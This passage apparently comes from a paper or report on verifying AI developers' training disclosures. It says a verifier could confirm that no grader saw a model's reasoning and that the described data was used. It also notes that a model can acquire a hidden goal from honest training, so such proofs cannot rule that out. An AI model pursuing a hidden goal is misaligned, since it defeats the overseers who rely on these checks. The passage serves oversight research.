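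Where the method works, it could let others check some disclosures. For example, if the records included everything that the graders received, a verifier could confirm that no grader saw the model's reasoning in the intervals the verifier repeated. The verifier could also confirm that the developer had used the data it described. But a model can acquire a hidden goal from honest training on data that looks harmless, so a valid proof of how the model was trained would not show that it has no hidden goal.
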